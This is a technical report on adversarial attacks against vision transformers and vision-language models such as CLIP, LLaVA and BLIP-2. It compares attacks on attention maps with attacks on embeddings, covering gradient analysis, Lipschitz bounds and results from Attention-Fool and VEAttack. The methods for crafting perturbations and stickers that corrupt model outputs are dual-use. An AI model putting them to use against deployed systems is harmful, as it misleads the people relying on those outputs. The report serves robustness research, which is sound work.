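# Attacking attention maps and embeddings together in vision-language models

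## How these models use attention and embeddings, and what it means to attack each

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, while others write the caption or answer questions about the picture. As with other neural networks that process images, someone who can compute how a VLM's output depends on each pixel can make the output wrong by altering the pixels slightly, often by less than a person would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

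Many of these attacks go through the image encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into vectors. An attacker can disturb the encoder's output vectors, called *embeddings*, which the rest of the system depends on. An attacker can also disturb *attention*, the mechanism by which vectors for different parts of the picture exchange information as the encoder computes its output. Disturbing attention will usually change the embeddings anyway, so it is not obvious that targeting both is worth the trouble. That depends on what each does inside the model.

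### One image through a vision transformer

The usual encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for sequences of words, to pictures with as few changes as possible. The paper's ViT-Base model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels cuts a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, the patch token (which in ViT-Base also happens to have length 768). The model then puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds to every token a position embedding that marks its place.

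These 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step followed by a small network that processes every token separately, so attention is the only place where tokens exchange anything. In the attention step the layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how much i should draw from j. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, and a softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

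A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

The table A is the attention map. Row i lists how much weight token i gives each token, including itself. The queries and keys determine these weights, and the model uses them to combine the content in the values.

Suppose a token has attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the first value. If a perturbation swaps the first and last scores, the output consists mostly of the third value, although no value has changed. A perturbation can also change the output by altering the values while the weights stay fixed. If all three values are equal, rearranging the weights has no effect on the output.

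ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, in units called heads, each with its own matrices and d = 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs and projects them back to length 768. One picture therefore produces 144 attention maps of 197 × 197 weights across the 12 layers, so a description of an attack on attention has to specify which layers and heads it covers. After the attention step, the layer adds the result to the token as it was before, which is called a residual connection. A token thus carries its earlier content forward whatever the attention map looks like.

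Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured how far across the image each attention head draws information. Some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. An altered patch in one corner can therefore affect a token for the opposite corner within a single layer, whereas in a convolutional network, the older kind of image model, information spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

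The 2020 model produced 197 output vectors but classified the picture using only the class token's vector, not those of the patch tokens. VLMs differ in which output vectors they use.

### Where the text comes in

CLIP, from OpenAI, keeps image and text apart until the very end. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes it, an image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector, a linear projection maps both into a shared space, and the model compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. To classify a picture, one encodes the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the class whose vector lies closest. When the encoder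 is a ViT, the image's vector comes from the class token. Patch tokens matter to the result only through what the class token has drawn from them by attention. (CLIP also comes with convolutional encoders, which have no class token and pool their features into one vector.)

In a fusion encoder, text tokens attend to image tokens. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, ALBEF. It first compares the image and text much as CLIP does, projecting the class token of each to 256 numbers. It then passes the whole sequence of image tokens, not just the class token, to a six-layer multimodal encoder with cross-attention in every layer. Cross-attention uses the same formula as before, except that the queries come from the text tokens and the keys and values come from the image tokens, so each word has its own weight for each image patch.

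LLaVA and its many relatives process text and image together in the language model's ordinary self-attention, with no cross-attention block. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the grid of patch features from a CLIP encoder, trying features from before and after its last layer, and multiplies each by a matrix that gives it the same length as a word embedding in the language model Vicuna. The resulting visual tokens go into the input sequence with the words of the question. More recent accounts, such as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describe a small multi-layer network in place of the single matrix. Either way, the language model's architecture needs no change. A LLaVA-type model therefore has attention maps in both the image encoder and the language model, and the language model receives the image as patch tokens, without the class token.

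Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout LLaVA's training, so the encoder inside LLaVA is the public CLIP encoder. An attacker can therefore compute its gradients without using the language model.

Other models fall between these designs and use an intermediate module. Liu and colleagues name two such modules, Flamingo's gated cross-attention and BLIP-2's Q-Former, as more sophisticated alternatives to their own matrix. BLIP-2 is a captioning model that many attack studies target. Its Q-Former extracts features from the encoder's output before anything reaches the language model. According to *MMNeuron* (2024), the extraction in the related model InstructBLIP also depends on the user's instruction.

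### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation δ is a set of small numbers that the attacker adds to an image, one for each colour value. The budget ε caps the size of each number. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 means that no colour value may change by more than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Each change is tiny, but an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker can choose all the changes together.

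The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss, a number that measures progress towards the goal, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker then changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that improves the loss. If a pixel's total change exceeds ε, the attacker clips it back to that limit. The process then repeats from the new image. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 steps of size 1/255, with ε set to 2/255 or 4/255. The procedure is the same whichever loss the attacker picks, so PGD can be used to attack both attention and embeddings.

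Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has and in what counts as success. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and its gradients. Mei and colleagues work in what they call a gray-box setting, where they have the image encoder's weights but neither the language model nor the user's question. An attacker without access to the victim's gradients can craft the image on a different model and hope that it also works on the victim. This is called transfer, and it tends to need larger perturbation budgets. Mei and colleagues raise theirs to 8/255 for transfer between CLIP variants and to 16/255 when the target has another kind of encoder. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce an answer the attacker chose.

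An attacker can also place a visible sticker on part of the picture. The sticker can have any content, but it covers a limited area and leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, so the attack is limited by area rather than by ε. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, mention stickers with written words, which CLIP "reads" while ignoring the rest of the scene. They treat these stickers as a separate threat model because anyone can see the manipulation. The literature calls such a sticker an adversarial patch, a term unrelated to the patches into which a ViT divides its input. Success rates for stickers are not comparable with those for perturbations limited by ε.

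### How studies measure the damage

Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, but the definition of success varies. For text retrieval, Silva and colleagues count an attack as successful at rank K if none of the correct captions is among the model's K best matches for the attacked image. A given success rate at rank 10 is therefore a stronger result than the same rate at rank 1.

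Captions are usually scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated caption matches captions written by people. Some papers multiply the score by 100. On clean photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures, Silva and colleagues report 1.2912 for BLIP-2, or 129.12 on the scale that Mei and colleagues use to report 115.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Mei and colleagues also report that their attack causes a degradation of 94.5%. This is the relative fall in average CIDEr across three models, from 104.8 to 5.8 at ε = 4/255, not the share of captions that are wrong.

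An attack's effect on question answering is measured by the drop in accuracy from the clean score, which may already be low. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scores only 37.1 on clean images from TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, and 10.1 after the attack. Tests such as POPE, which check whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, use an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. For pixel-by-pixel tasks, Silva and colleagues measure segmentation by its overlap with the true regions, which damage lowers, and depth estimation by its error, which damage raises.

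### Two targets

An embedding loss measures how far the encoder's output vectors have moved from their clean values. The perturbation can move them by changing the value vectors, the attention weights, the outputs of the small networks between attention steps, or any combination of these. An attention loss measures how far the weights in A, or the query-key scores behind them, have moved from their clean values. It targets how information is routed and has no term for the encoder's output. Silva and colleagues add the two losses in a single objective.

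The two attacks overlap a good deal in practice. A perturbation that moves the output a long way generally also disturbs some attention maps, and one that scrambles the maps generally moves the output. Combining the attacks helps only where one loss leads to damage that the other would not cause within the same budget.

An attacker using an embedding loss must also choose which embedding to target, and the choice can greatly change the result. Mei and colleagues attacked the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 2/255, applying the same loss to different tokens. The COCO caption score fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when they moved the class token, and to 10.8 when they moved the patch tokens. This gap is to be expected because LLaVA never receives the class token, so attacking it harms the model only through side effects on the patch tokens. A comparison of attention and embedding attacks therefore tests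 only a weak embedding attack if the embedding loss acts on a token the victim model does not use.

The term "attention map" also has another meaning. In much of the older work on convolutional networks, it means a heatmap over the image that researchers compute after a prediction to show which regions influenced it. Li and colleagues inspect ALBEF with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that produces heatmaps of this kind. No later layer takes such a heatmap as input, whereas the table A is part of the model's computation. An attack on a convolutional network may well change the heatmap without changing any routing, because the network has no A.

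### An early case

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked whether attention might protect a model in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*. Some researchers had found that adversarial images made for classifiers failed against object detectors, and it seemed possible that a model that first chooses where to look would be harder to mislead. Xu, Chen and colleagues ran white-box, targeted attacks on DenseCap, which proposes regions of an image and captions each one, and on two question-answering models, MCB and N2NMN.

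The attacks nearly always worked, except when the target answer made no sense for the question. Xu and colleagues paired 1,000 images with five target captions for DenseCap, and in all but 17 of the 5,000 cases at least one of the model's top five captions came near the target by a fairly loose similarity score. On 100 hand-picked combinations of image, question and plausible wrong answer, both question-answering models gave the wrong answer every time. On 30,000 random combinations, the success rate was about 94% to 96%. It fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN when the target didn't fit the question, such as a colour in reply to "how many", so the high rates hold for answers that the model might have given anyway. The attacks also had a looser budget than is used today, with the root-mean-square change over the picture limited to 20, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale, and no cap on the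 change to any single pixel.

MCB and N2NMN do not contain a ViT. Their attention map is a single set of weights over the features of a convolutional network, and the model learns to compute these weights from the image and the question. Unlike a saliency map, the attention map is part of the model's computation, and the attack shifted it in the examples that Xu and colleagues show. When asked about a stop sign, both models put their weight on the sign in the clean image and on a nearby street sign in the attacked image, where they answered that it was a one-way sign. The attack on DenseCap deliberately left the proposed regions unchanged. The model still outlined plates correctly but labelled every one "a window on a building", so a model can evidently locate an object correctly and still give the wrong answer.

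None of these attacks used a loss on attention. Xu and colleagues optimised for the target answer or caption, and the heatmaps of the question-answering models shifted as a by-product. Their evidence on attention consists of a few pictures, with no measurements. The perturbation changed the convolutional features, which these models use to compute both the attention weights and the content that the weights select. The misplaced attention may therefore have caused the wrong answers or merely accompanied them.

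## What mathematical analysis says about attention as a target

Suppose one query in a vision transformer has scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1 for four tokens. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If the first token's value vector is (1, 0) and the other three are each (0, 1), the output is their weighted average, about (0.87, 0.13). If a perturbation changes the scores to 2, 3, 1 and 1, the weights become about 0.22, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.08, and the output becomes about (0.22, 0.78), although the value vectors have not changed.

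The same example shows how an attacker can overlook attention. The first weight, a, changes with the first score at a rate of a(1 − a), which is about 0.11 here. Raising the first score to 8 increases the weight to 0.997 and reduces the rate to 0.003. PGD follows gradients, so it would have almost no signal to change this score. Yet if the score fell by 5.9 points, to 2.1, half of the weight would go to the other tokens. A softmax in this flat region is called saturated.

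### Two paths for the gradient

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Give Me Your Attention* that saturation misleads ordinary attacks on vision transformers. They study visible stickers that cover one patch of the image, but their gradient analysis does not depend on the kind of perturbation.

An attention head computes AXW, where X holds the input tokens, one per row, and W is the matrix that turns tokens into values. The attention map A also depends on X, so the tokens enter the formula twice. By the product rule, a small change dX in the tokens changes the output by

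(dA)XW + A(dX)W

The gradient that an attacker computes is the sum of two terms, one from changing the attention weights while the values stay fixed and one from changing the values while the weights stay fixed.

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the sizes of the two terms entry by entry and took the median over tokens and heads. On one natural image, in the first six layers of several ViTs and DeiTs (ViTs with a more data-efficient training recipe), the median ratio of the weight term to the value term was between 0.027 and 0.066. They summarise this by saying that the weight path is about 20 times smaller than the value path. An attack such as PGD, which uses the gradient of the model's final loss, is therefore guided mainly by changes in the values, almost as if the attention weights were constant.

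The gap varies with depth. When Lovisotto and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 images and all 12 layers, the ratio in the last layer ranged from 0.10 for the largest DeiT to 0.47 for the small ViT, so the weight path there was only about two to ten times smaller. The ViTs tended to have larger ratios than the DeiTs in the later layers, and stickers generally did more damage to the ViTs. That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only six models, which differ in other ways.

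A median can also hide a minority of entries in which the weight path is large, and a few heads may be enough to mislead a model. More importantly, the ratio describes only the effect of very small changes. In the saturated example above, the gradient is close to zero, but a large change in the score would alter most of the output. Attention with a small gradient through the weights may therefore be hard to disturb, or it may be easy to disturb once the attacker gets past the flat region.

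Lovisotto and colleagues address softmax saturation by defining the attention loss on the scores before the softmax, so raising a score by one point raises the loss by the same amount whether or not the softmax is saturated. The gradient of a loss on the weights after the softmax, such as the one used in Patch-Fool, an attack developed at about the same time, still has to pass through the softmax's flat region. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds the score-based loss to the usual classification loss, which lowered accuracy further on most of the models they tested.

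### How one key can capture every query

Lovisotto and colleagues examined whether an attacker who targets the attention scores can change them enough to succeed. They used an artificial setting with random tokens, in which every feature has mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies each token by −w, and the key matrix multiplies it by w. The attacker may change one token by at most ε in each coordinate, and succeeds if that token receives an attention weight of at least 0.99 from at least 95% of the queries.

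The change needed for success shrank as the weights w, the dimension d or the size of the mean μ grew. A short calculation shows why. If the attacker lowers every coordinate of the chosen token by ε, each query's score for that token's key rises by

w²ε(μ√d + z)

where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that differs from query to query. With d = 64, μ = 0.5 and w = ε = 1, the rise is 4 + z, so practically every query moves towards the altered key. With μ = 0 only z remains, and the change attracts about half of the queries while it repels the other half.

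Geometrically, a non-zero mean puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, and moving the key in that direction brings it closer to all of them. If queries and keys are intermingled, moving a key closer to some queries takes it farther from others.

Trained models meet these conditions to some extent. Their dimensions are large by design. The normalisation layers before attention usually include a learned shift, so the inputs are not centred on zero, and many implementations add separate biases to queries and keys, which has a similar effect. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the size of the weights by computing the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices, which is the greatest factor by which the product can stretch any vector. In layer 1 of ViT-B, this value was 0.80 at random initialisation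 and 60.96 after training. In the corresponding DeiT, it was 175.28.

These values fall with depth in ViT-B, where the largest singular value was 4.83 by layer 6, about four times its value at random initialisation. In DETR, an object detector that runs a transformer on convolutional network features, the largest singular value rose from 7.93 in layer 1 to 49.82 in layer 5. The most exposed layer therefore depends on the model, and an attack that works through the first layer of one model may need to target a deeper layer in another.

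A large singular value means that a small change along one particular direction can have a large effect on the scores, but the permitted changes to the pixels may not move any token along that direction. The artificial setting is also closer to a sticker than to a faint perturbation, because a sticker over one patch gives the attacker nearly free control of one token, while a perturbation of 2/255 moves all the tokens a little, including the queries. The analysis makes it plausible, but does not establish, that one key can capture attention under a faint perturbation.

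### How fast the output can change

A function's Lipschitz constant measures its sensitivity. It is the smallest K such that a change of size s in the input never changes the output by more than K times s. A small constant would guarantee that small perturbations change the output only slightly, however the attacker found them.

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning no limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input, if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* by considering a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs their average. When the token moves slightly away from zero, the softmax favours some tokens over others, and the output changes faster the more widely those tokens are spread.

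If three tokens are the single numbers 0, t and −t, and the query, key and value multipliers are all 1, the first output changes at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3 with respect to the first token. The rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be any number, no constant bounds this rate for all inputs.

Real transformers do not receive arbitrary inputs, because normalisation layers limit the length of every token before it reaches attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, studied this bounded case. Write n for the number of tokens, R for their greatest length, and B for the product of the query and key matrices divided by √d. For a single head, the Lipschitz constant is then at most

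√3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖B‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value of a matrix. For fixed weights and token lengths, this grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. The bound also contains the query-key product that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, so larger singular values leave more room for the output to change.

Castin and colleagues showed that the √n bound is tight up to a constant factor over the range of lengths that matters in practice. The inputs that reach it can consist of one token in one place and all the others bunched together elsewhere. On ordinary text in BERT, a language model, the measured constant grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n. For a ViT with 197 tokens, the square root is about 14 and the fourth root about 3.7, though neither number is a measurement on images. In pretrained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew faster than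 √n, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors.

Cross-attention behaves similarly. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a cross-attention head has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded and the numbers of queries and keys are fixed. This covers the step in which words attend to image patches. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, likewise reports only local bounds for standard self-attention and none that hold for arbitrary inputs.

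None of these bounds separates the weight path from the value path. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that does. At a given input, the sensitivity of a head is at most

‖W‖ · (‖A‖ + 2‖X‖²‖B‖ · m)

The term ‖A‖ comes from the value path, and the term with m comes from the weight path. Here m measures how strongly the softmax responds to changes in its scores, at the query where that response is strongest. For a query whose two largest weights are a₁ and a₂, the response is at most a₁(1 − a₁ + a₂). It is about 0.15 for the first set of weights in the example above and 0.004 when the first score is 8. It is 1/n when a query spreads its attention evenly over n tokens. It reaches its maximum of one half when two tokens split all the weight equally, so attention is most sensitive to small changes in that case.

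The value path follows a different pattern. ‖A‖ is 1 when attention is uniform, but √n when every query gives all its weight to the same token. Any change to that token's value then reaches every output, so an attacker who has drawn the queries to one token has more to gain from changing its content. This is one reason attacks on attention and content might reinforce each other, although Yudin and colleagues do not test the combination.

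To test whether controlling m makes a model more robust, they trained with a penalty that pushes attention towards the uniform or the one-hot extreme. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the penalty raised ViT-B's accuracy under a four-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, accuracy at ε = 2/255 rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

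Yudin and colleagues treat concentrated attention as a source of stability, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues think it leaves a weakness in place that gradient attacks fail to find. Both views are consistent with the mathematics, since a bound on the local slope does not limit what happens after a large change in the scores. Part of the gain against PGD may therefore come from gradients that have become harder to follow. Attacking the scores before the softmax would be a natural way to test this.

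All these constants also describe a single attention layer, and they measure changes in tokens, not pixels. Kim and colleagues note that the standard way to bound a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but over a dozen layers the product can far exceed any change that occurs in practice. The Lipschitz results thus limit how much an attacker may be able to change a layer's output, and they show that large changes are possible for some artificial inputs. They do not show that an attack on attention succeeds on a photograph.

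### From the encoder to the language model

There are also mathematical arguments for attacking embeddings. Mei and colleagues, whose attack VEAttack moves the encoder's patch tokens, state two propositions about LLaVA-type models. The first concerns the projector, which converts patch tokens into inputs for the language model.

Suppose the projector is a single matrix P and the attack changes the patch tokens by D, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The change after projection is then at least σD, where σ is the smallest singular value of P, because P acts on each patch token separately and multiplies the length of any vector by at least σ. If σ is positive, the projection therefore cannot cancel the change to the tokens.

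LLaVA's projector maps 1,024 numbers per token to 4,096, which makes a positive σ possible. A projector to fewer dimensions would always erase changes in some directions. Mei and colleagues measured σ ≈ 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of size 10 in the patch tokens would have a size of at least about 6 after projection.

The proposition assumes a linear projector, while many models use a small network with a non-linear step between two matrices. LLaVA-1.5 has such a network, so the figure of 0.597 presumably describes one of its matrices. A non-linear step can remove differences. For example, a unit that outputs zero for every negative input gives the same result for −3 and −1. A similar lower bound may still hold for small changes around a particular image, but one would have to compute it for that image. In Mei and colleagues' measurements, the change after projection grows with the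 change before it. However, a change in the language model's input doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, and the proposition doesn't cover the model's answers.

Attacking the class token is a poor way to move the patch tokens. By the second proposition, the resulting change in the n patch tokens is at most about 3/√n times the change in the class token. For the CLIP encoder that Mei and colleagues use as their example, which has 256 patches, the bound is 3/16, or about 0.19.

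The proof traces a change in the class token's output back through one attention layer to the layer's inputs, then forward to the patch tokens. With n patches and uniform attention, every attention weight is 1/(n + 1). Each patch token then receives three contributions, each about 1/(n + 1) of the original change: one from the altered class token, one from all the altered patches together, and one from its own altered input through the residual connection. The total change across the n patches, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is about 3/√n of the original change.

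To derive this result, Mei and colleagues treat attention as nearly uniform, hold its weights constant, take the largest singular value of the value matrix to be near 1, and leave out the small networks between attention steps. They then extend the result from one layer to the whole encoder by assuming that the perturbation stays the same size through the earlier layers. However, they measured the largest singular value as 1.23, which makes the constant in the proof almost 4 and the ratio for 256 patches 0.25.

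The last step, which carries the ratio over to the projected tokens, also has a gap. The proof divides one lower bound by another, so σ cancels. A strict bound would divide the largest possible change in one case by the smallest possible change in the other, multiplying the result by the ratio of the projector's largest singular value to its smallest. If this factor is large, the guarantee disappears. The caption scores reported earlier do agree with the direction of the claim, since they fell much further when the attack moved the patch tokens than when it moved the class token. The proposition is therefore best read as an explanation of that difference in scores, not as a general law.

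The proof also holds the attention weights constant, so it excludes any effect an attack has by changing them. It describes how an attack on the class token spreads through the values alone, which is how Lovisotto and colleagues expect an ordinary gradient attack to behave. It does not show whether an attack that deliberately changes the weights would spread further.

### Whether two losses can beat one

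The results so far give reasons to attack attention and reasons to attack embeddings, but they do not show that an attacker should do both within one budget. The following argument is original to this report, though it relies only on the definition of a gradient.

Let g be the gradient of the attention loss with respect to the pixels, and δ a small step in which no pixel changes by more than ε. To first order, the step changes the attention loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels. This sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. To first order, therefore, a step chosen to raise both the attention and embedding losses cannot raise the attention loss more than a step chosen to raise that loss alone. The same holds for the embedding loss.

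An image of two pixels is enough to show what a joint step does. Set ε = 1 and give both losses equal weight.

| Gradients (attention; embedding) | Attack | Step | Change in attention loss | Change in embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1); (−1, 3) | attention only | (1, −1) | +4 | −4 |
| | embedding only | (−1, 1) | −4 | +4 |
| | both | (1, 1) | +2 | +2 |
| (3, 1); (−4, 2) | attention only | (1, 1) | +4 | −2 |
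| | embedding only | (−1, 1) | −2 | +6 |
| | both | (−1, 1) | −2 | +6 |

With the first pair of gradients, the joint step is a compromise that raises each loss half as much as a step aimed at that loss alone would. With the second pair, the joint step is identical to the embedding step, and the attention loss falls. Doubling the weight of the attention loss makes the joint step identical to the attention step instead, which is still not a compromise.

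The relative weight of the losses can therefore determine whether a combined attack succeeds. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1% with the classification loss alone, and to 0.1% when they added their attention loss with queries and keys rescaled to a common size. Without the rescaling, the combined attack left accuracy at 81.6%, close to the clean score. They suspect this happened because the losses of different heads were no longer comparable in size.

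Adding a second loss can also bring little benefit. When Mei and colleagues added a loss on the language model's internal states to their embedding loss, captions became slightly worse on one dataset and slightly better on the other, and the attack took nearly four times as long.

A joint attack can still be the better choice if the task depends on both quantities. Suppose a model fails only when each loss rises by at least 1. In the first example, neither dedicated step achieves this, but the joint step does. If failure depended on the attention loss alone, the dedicated attention step would be better. More generally, if damage is a smooth function of the two losses, its gradient is a weighted sum of their gradients by the chain rule. A joint loss with these weights then gives the right direction, but the weights depend on the image and change during the attack. An attacker who can compute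 the damage directly does not need to guess the weights, so this argument favours joint losses mainly when the attacker does not know the task or lacks access to the rest of the model.

The language model in LLaVA receives only the patch tokens, so the encoder's attention maps can affect the answer only by changing those tokens. An embedding loss measures just the size of that change, as a distance or angle from the clean values, and two changes of equal size can do very different harm. Mei and colleagues chose the angle over the squared distance partly because they feared that squared distance would concentrate the change in a few dimensions to which the projector might be less sensitive. An attention loss could help indirectly, by steering the embeddings in a more harmful direction without moving them further.

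The other possible source of a gain is the optimiser. The first-order argument describes one small step, but an attack takes many steps over a curved loss surface. In the saturated example, an embedding loss gives PGD almost no gradient for lowering the dominant score, while a loss on the score itself provides a gradient that saturation doesn't weaken. Once the score has fallen far enough, the softmax becomes sensitive to it again, and lowering it further can improve the embedding loss too.

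A similar problem arises at the first step. A loss that measures distance from the clean embedding has its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly randomised image. A loss that raises the scores for one key generally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

The perturbation that maximizes the embedding loss moves the embeddings at least as far as any other within the budget, and this part of the argument holds without approximation. If a combined attack ends with a larger embedding loss than an attack on embeddings alone, the embedding attack has not found its best solution, and more steps or a different starting point might close the gap. If the combined attack moves the embeddings less but does more damage, the direction of the change must matter in a way the embedding loss does not capture. Experiments can distinguish these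 explanations by reporting both losses and the damage to the task after each attack.

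## Experiments on image-only transformers

Researchers first added an attention loss to an ordinary attack in experiments on image classifiers and object detectors, which process no text. Most of these experiments use a visible sticker whose pixels can take any value, rather than an imperceptible perturbation. They combine the attention loss with a loss on the model's final output, usually the cross-entropy that classifiers minimise in training, rather than with an embedding loss. They therefore test whether attacking attention improves an attack that can already follow the gradient of the task loss.

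### Attention-Fool on classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues, who had found that ordinary gradients mostly bypass the attention weights, designed Attention-Fool to attack the query-key scores directly. Their sticker covers exactly one 16 × 16 patch of the image and so determines the content of one token. Write Bⱼₛ for the score, before the softmax, between token j's query and the key of the sticker's token s. The loss for one head is the average of this score over all n queries:

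L = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼₛ

The attacker raises the loss L to draw attention to the sticker, but does not know in advance which of ViT-B's 144 heads are easiest to capture. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore combine the heads' losses with a smooth maximum, log Σ exp(L), which favours heads where the loss is already high. If two heads have losses of 3 and 0, its gradient gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Averaging L over the heads would instead reward small changes in all of them as much as large changes in a few.

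ViT classifiers make their decision from the class token, so Lovisotto and colleagues also tried a variant that uses only the class token's query. In both variants, they add the attention loss to the cross-entropy loss.

They tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. They placed the sticker in the top left corner and optimized it with 250 steps of PGD. The sticker covers 0.5% of an image 224 pixels wide and 0.17% of one 384 pixels wide. They then repeated the tests with momentum, which makes each step follow a running average of recent gradients. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly.

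| Attack | ViT-B, 224 | ViT-B, 384 | DeiT-B, 224 | DeiT-B, 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 13.5 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| + attention, all queries | 5.0 | 18.0 | 35.5 | 55.1 |
| + attention, class token | 2.6 | 13.0 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| Cross-entropy, momentum | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| + attention, all queries | 0.1 | 2.5 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
| + attention, class token | 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

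Without momentum, the class-token loss lowers ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%, but DeiT-B's only from 36.0% to 33.7%, a difference of 23 images. Momentum alone lowers ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%, so a better optimiser could provide most of the apparent benefit of attacking attention at this resolution. At 384 pixels, however, the class-token loss still lowers ViT-B's accuracy by 11.3 points when the attack already uses momentum. On DeiT-B at 224 pixels, the loss over all queries slightly weakens the attack with momentum.

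The smooth maximum made little difference. With momentum and all queries, a plain average over heads and layers also left ViT-B at 0.1%, and DeiT-B at 17.5%, slightly below the 19.3% of the smooth maximum. This is probably because Lovisotto and colleagues rescale queries and keys to an average length of 1 and then divide their dot products by 8, which keeps the scores small. For losses of 0.2 and 0, the smooth maximum gives nearly equal weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A hard maximum, which follows only the head with the highest loss, left ViT-B at 45.5%.

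The choice of layer mattered much more. Against ViT-B, an attention loss on the first layer alone reduced accuracy to 0.0%, but the same loss on the second layer reduced it only to 39.1%, compared with 3.1% for cross-entropy with no attention loss. On DeiT-B, no single layer improved on cross-entropy alone, and the best, layer 8, left accuracy at 18.4%. An attention loss on the wrong layer evidently diverts the perturbation from changes that would have reduced accuracy more.

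The benefit was also unclear in targeted attacks, where Lovisotto and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong class. Adding the class-token loss lowered the success rate on ViT-B from 30.0% to 19.5% without momentum, but raised it from 42.7% to 43.6% with momentum. They suspect that targeted attacks need a different weighting. An untargeted attack increases the cross-entropy for the right class, which has no upper limit, whereas a targeted attack decreases the cross-entropy for the chosen class, which cannot fall below zero.

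### The detector DETR

A classifier gives one answer per image, so a sticker needs to affect only the class token. An object detector has to find objects across the whole image, so it is a better test of whether a sticker can spread its influence through attention. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, which passes the features of a convolutional network to a transformer, on 100 COCO images. They optimised the sticker for 1,000 steps to make the detector classify everything as background. Their attention loss covered only the first transformer layer and one token among at least 625.

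They measured the damage with mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding the right objects in the right places. They ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the sticker, so the score reflects objects elsewhere in the image. The convolutional network was a ResNet with 50 or 101 layers (R50 or R101), in a standard version or one with twice the resolution. These are the results for a sticker of 64 × 64 pixels:

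| Attack | R50 | R50, double resolution | R101 | R101, double resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| Output loss | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| Attention loss | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |
| Both | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |

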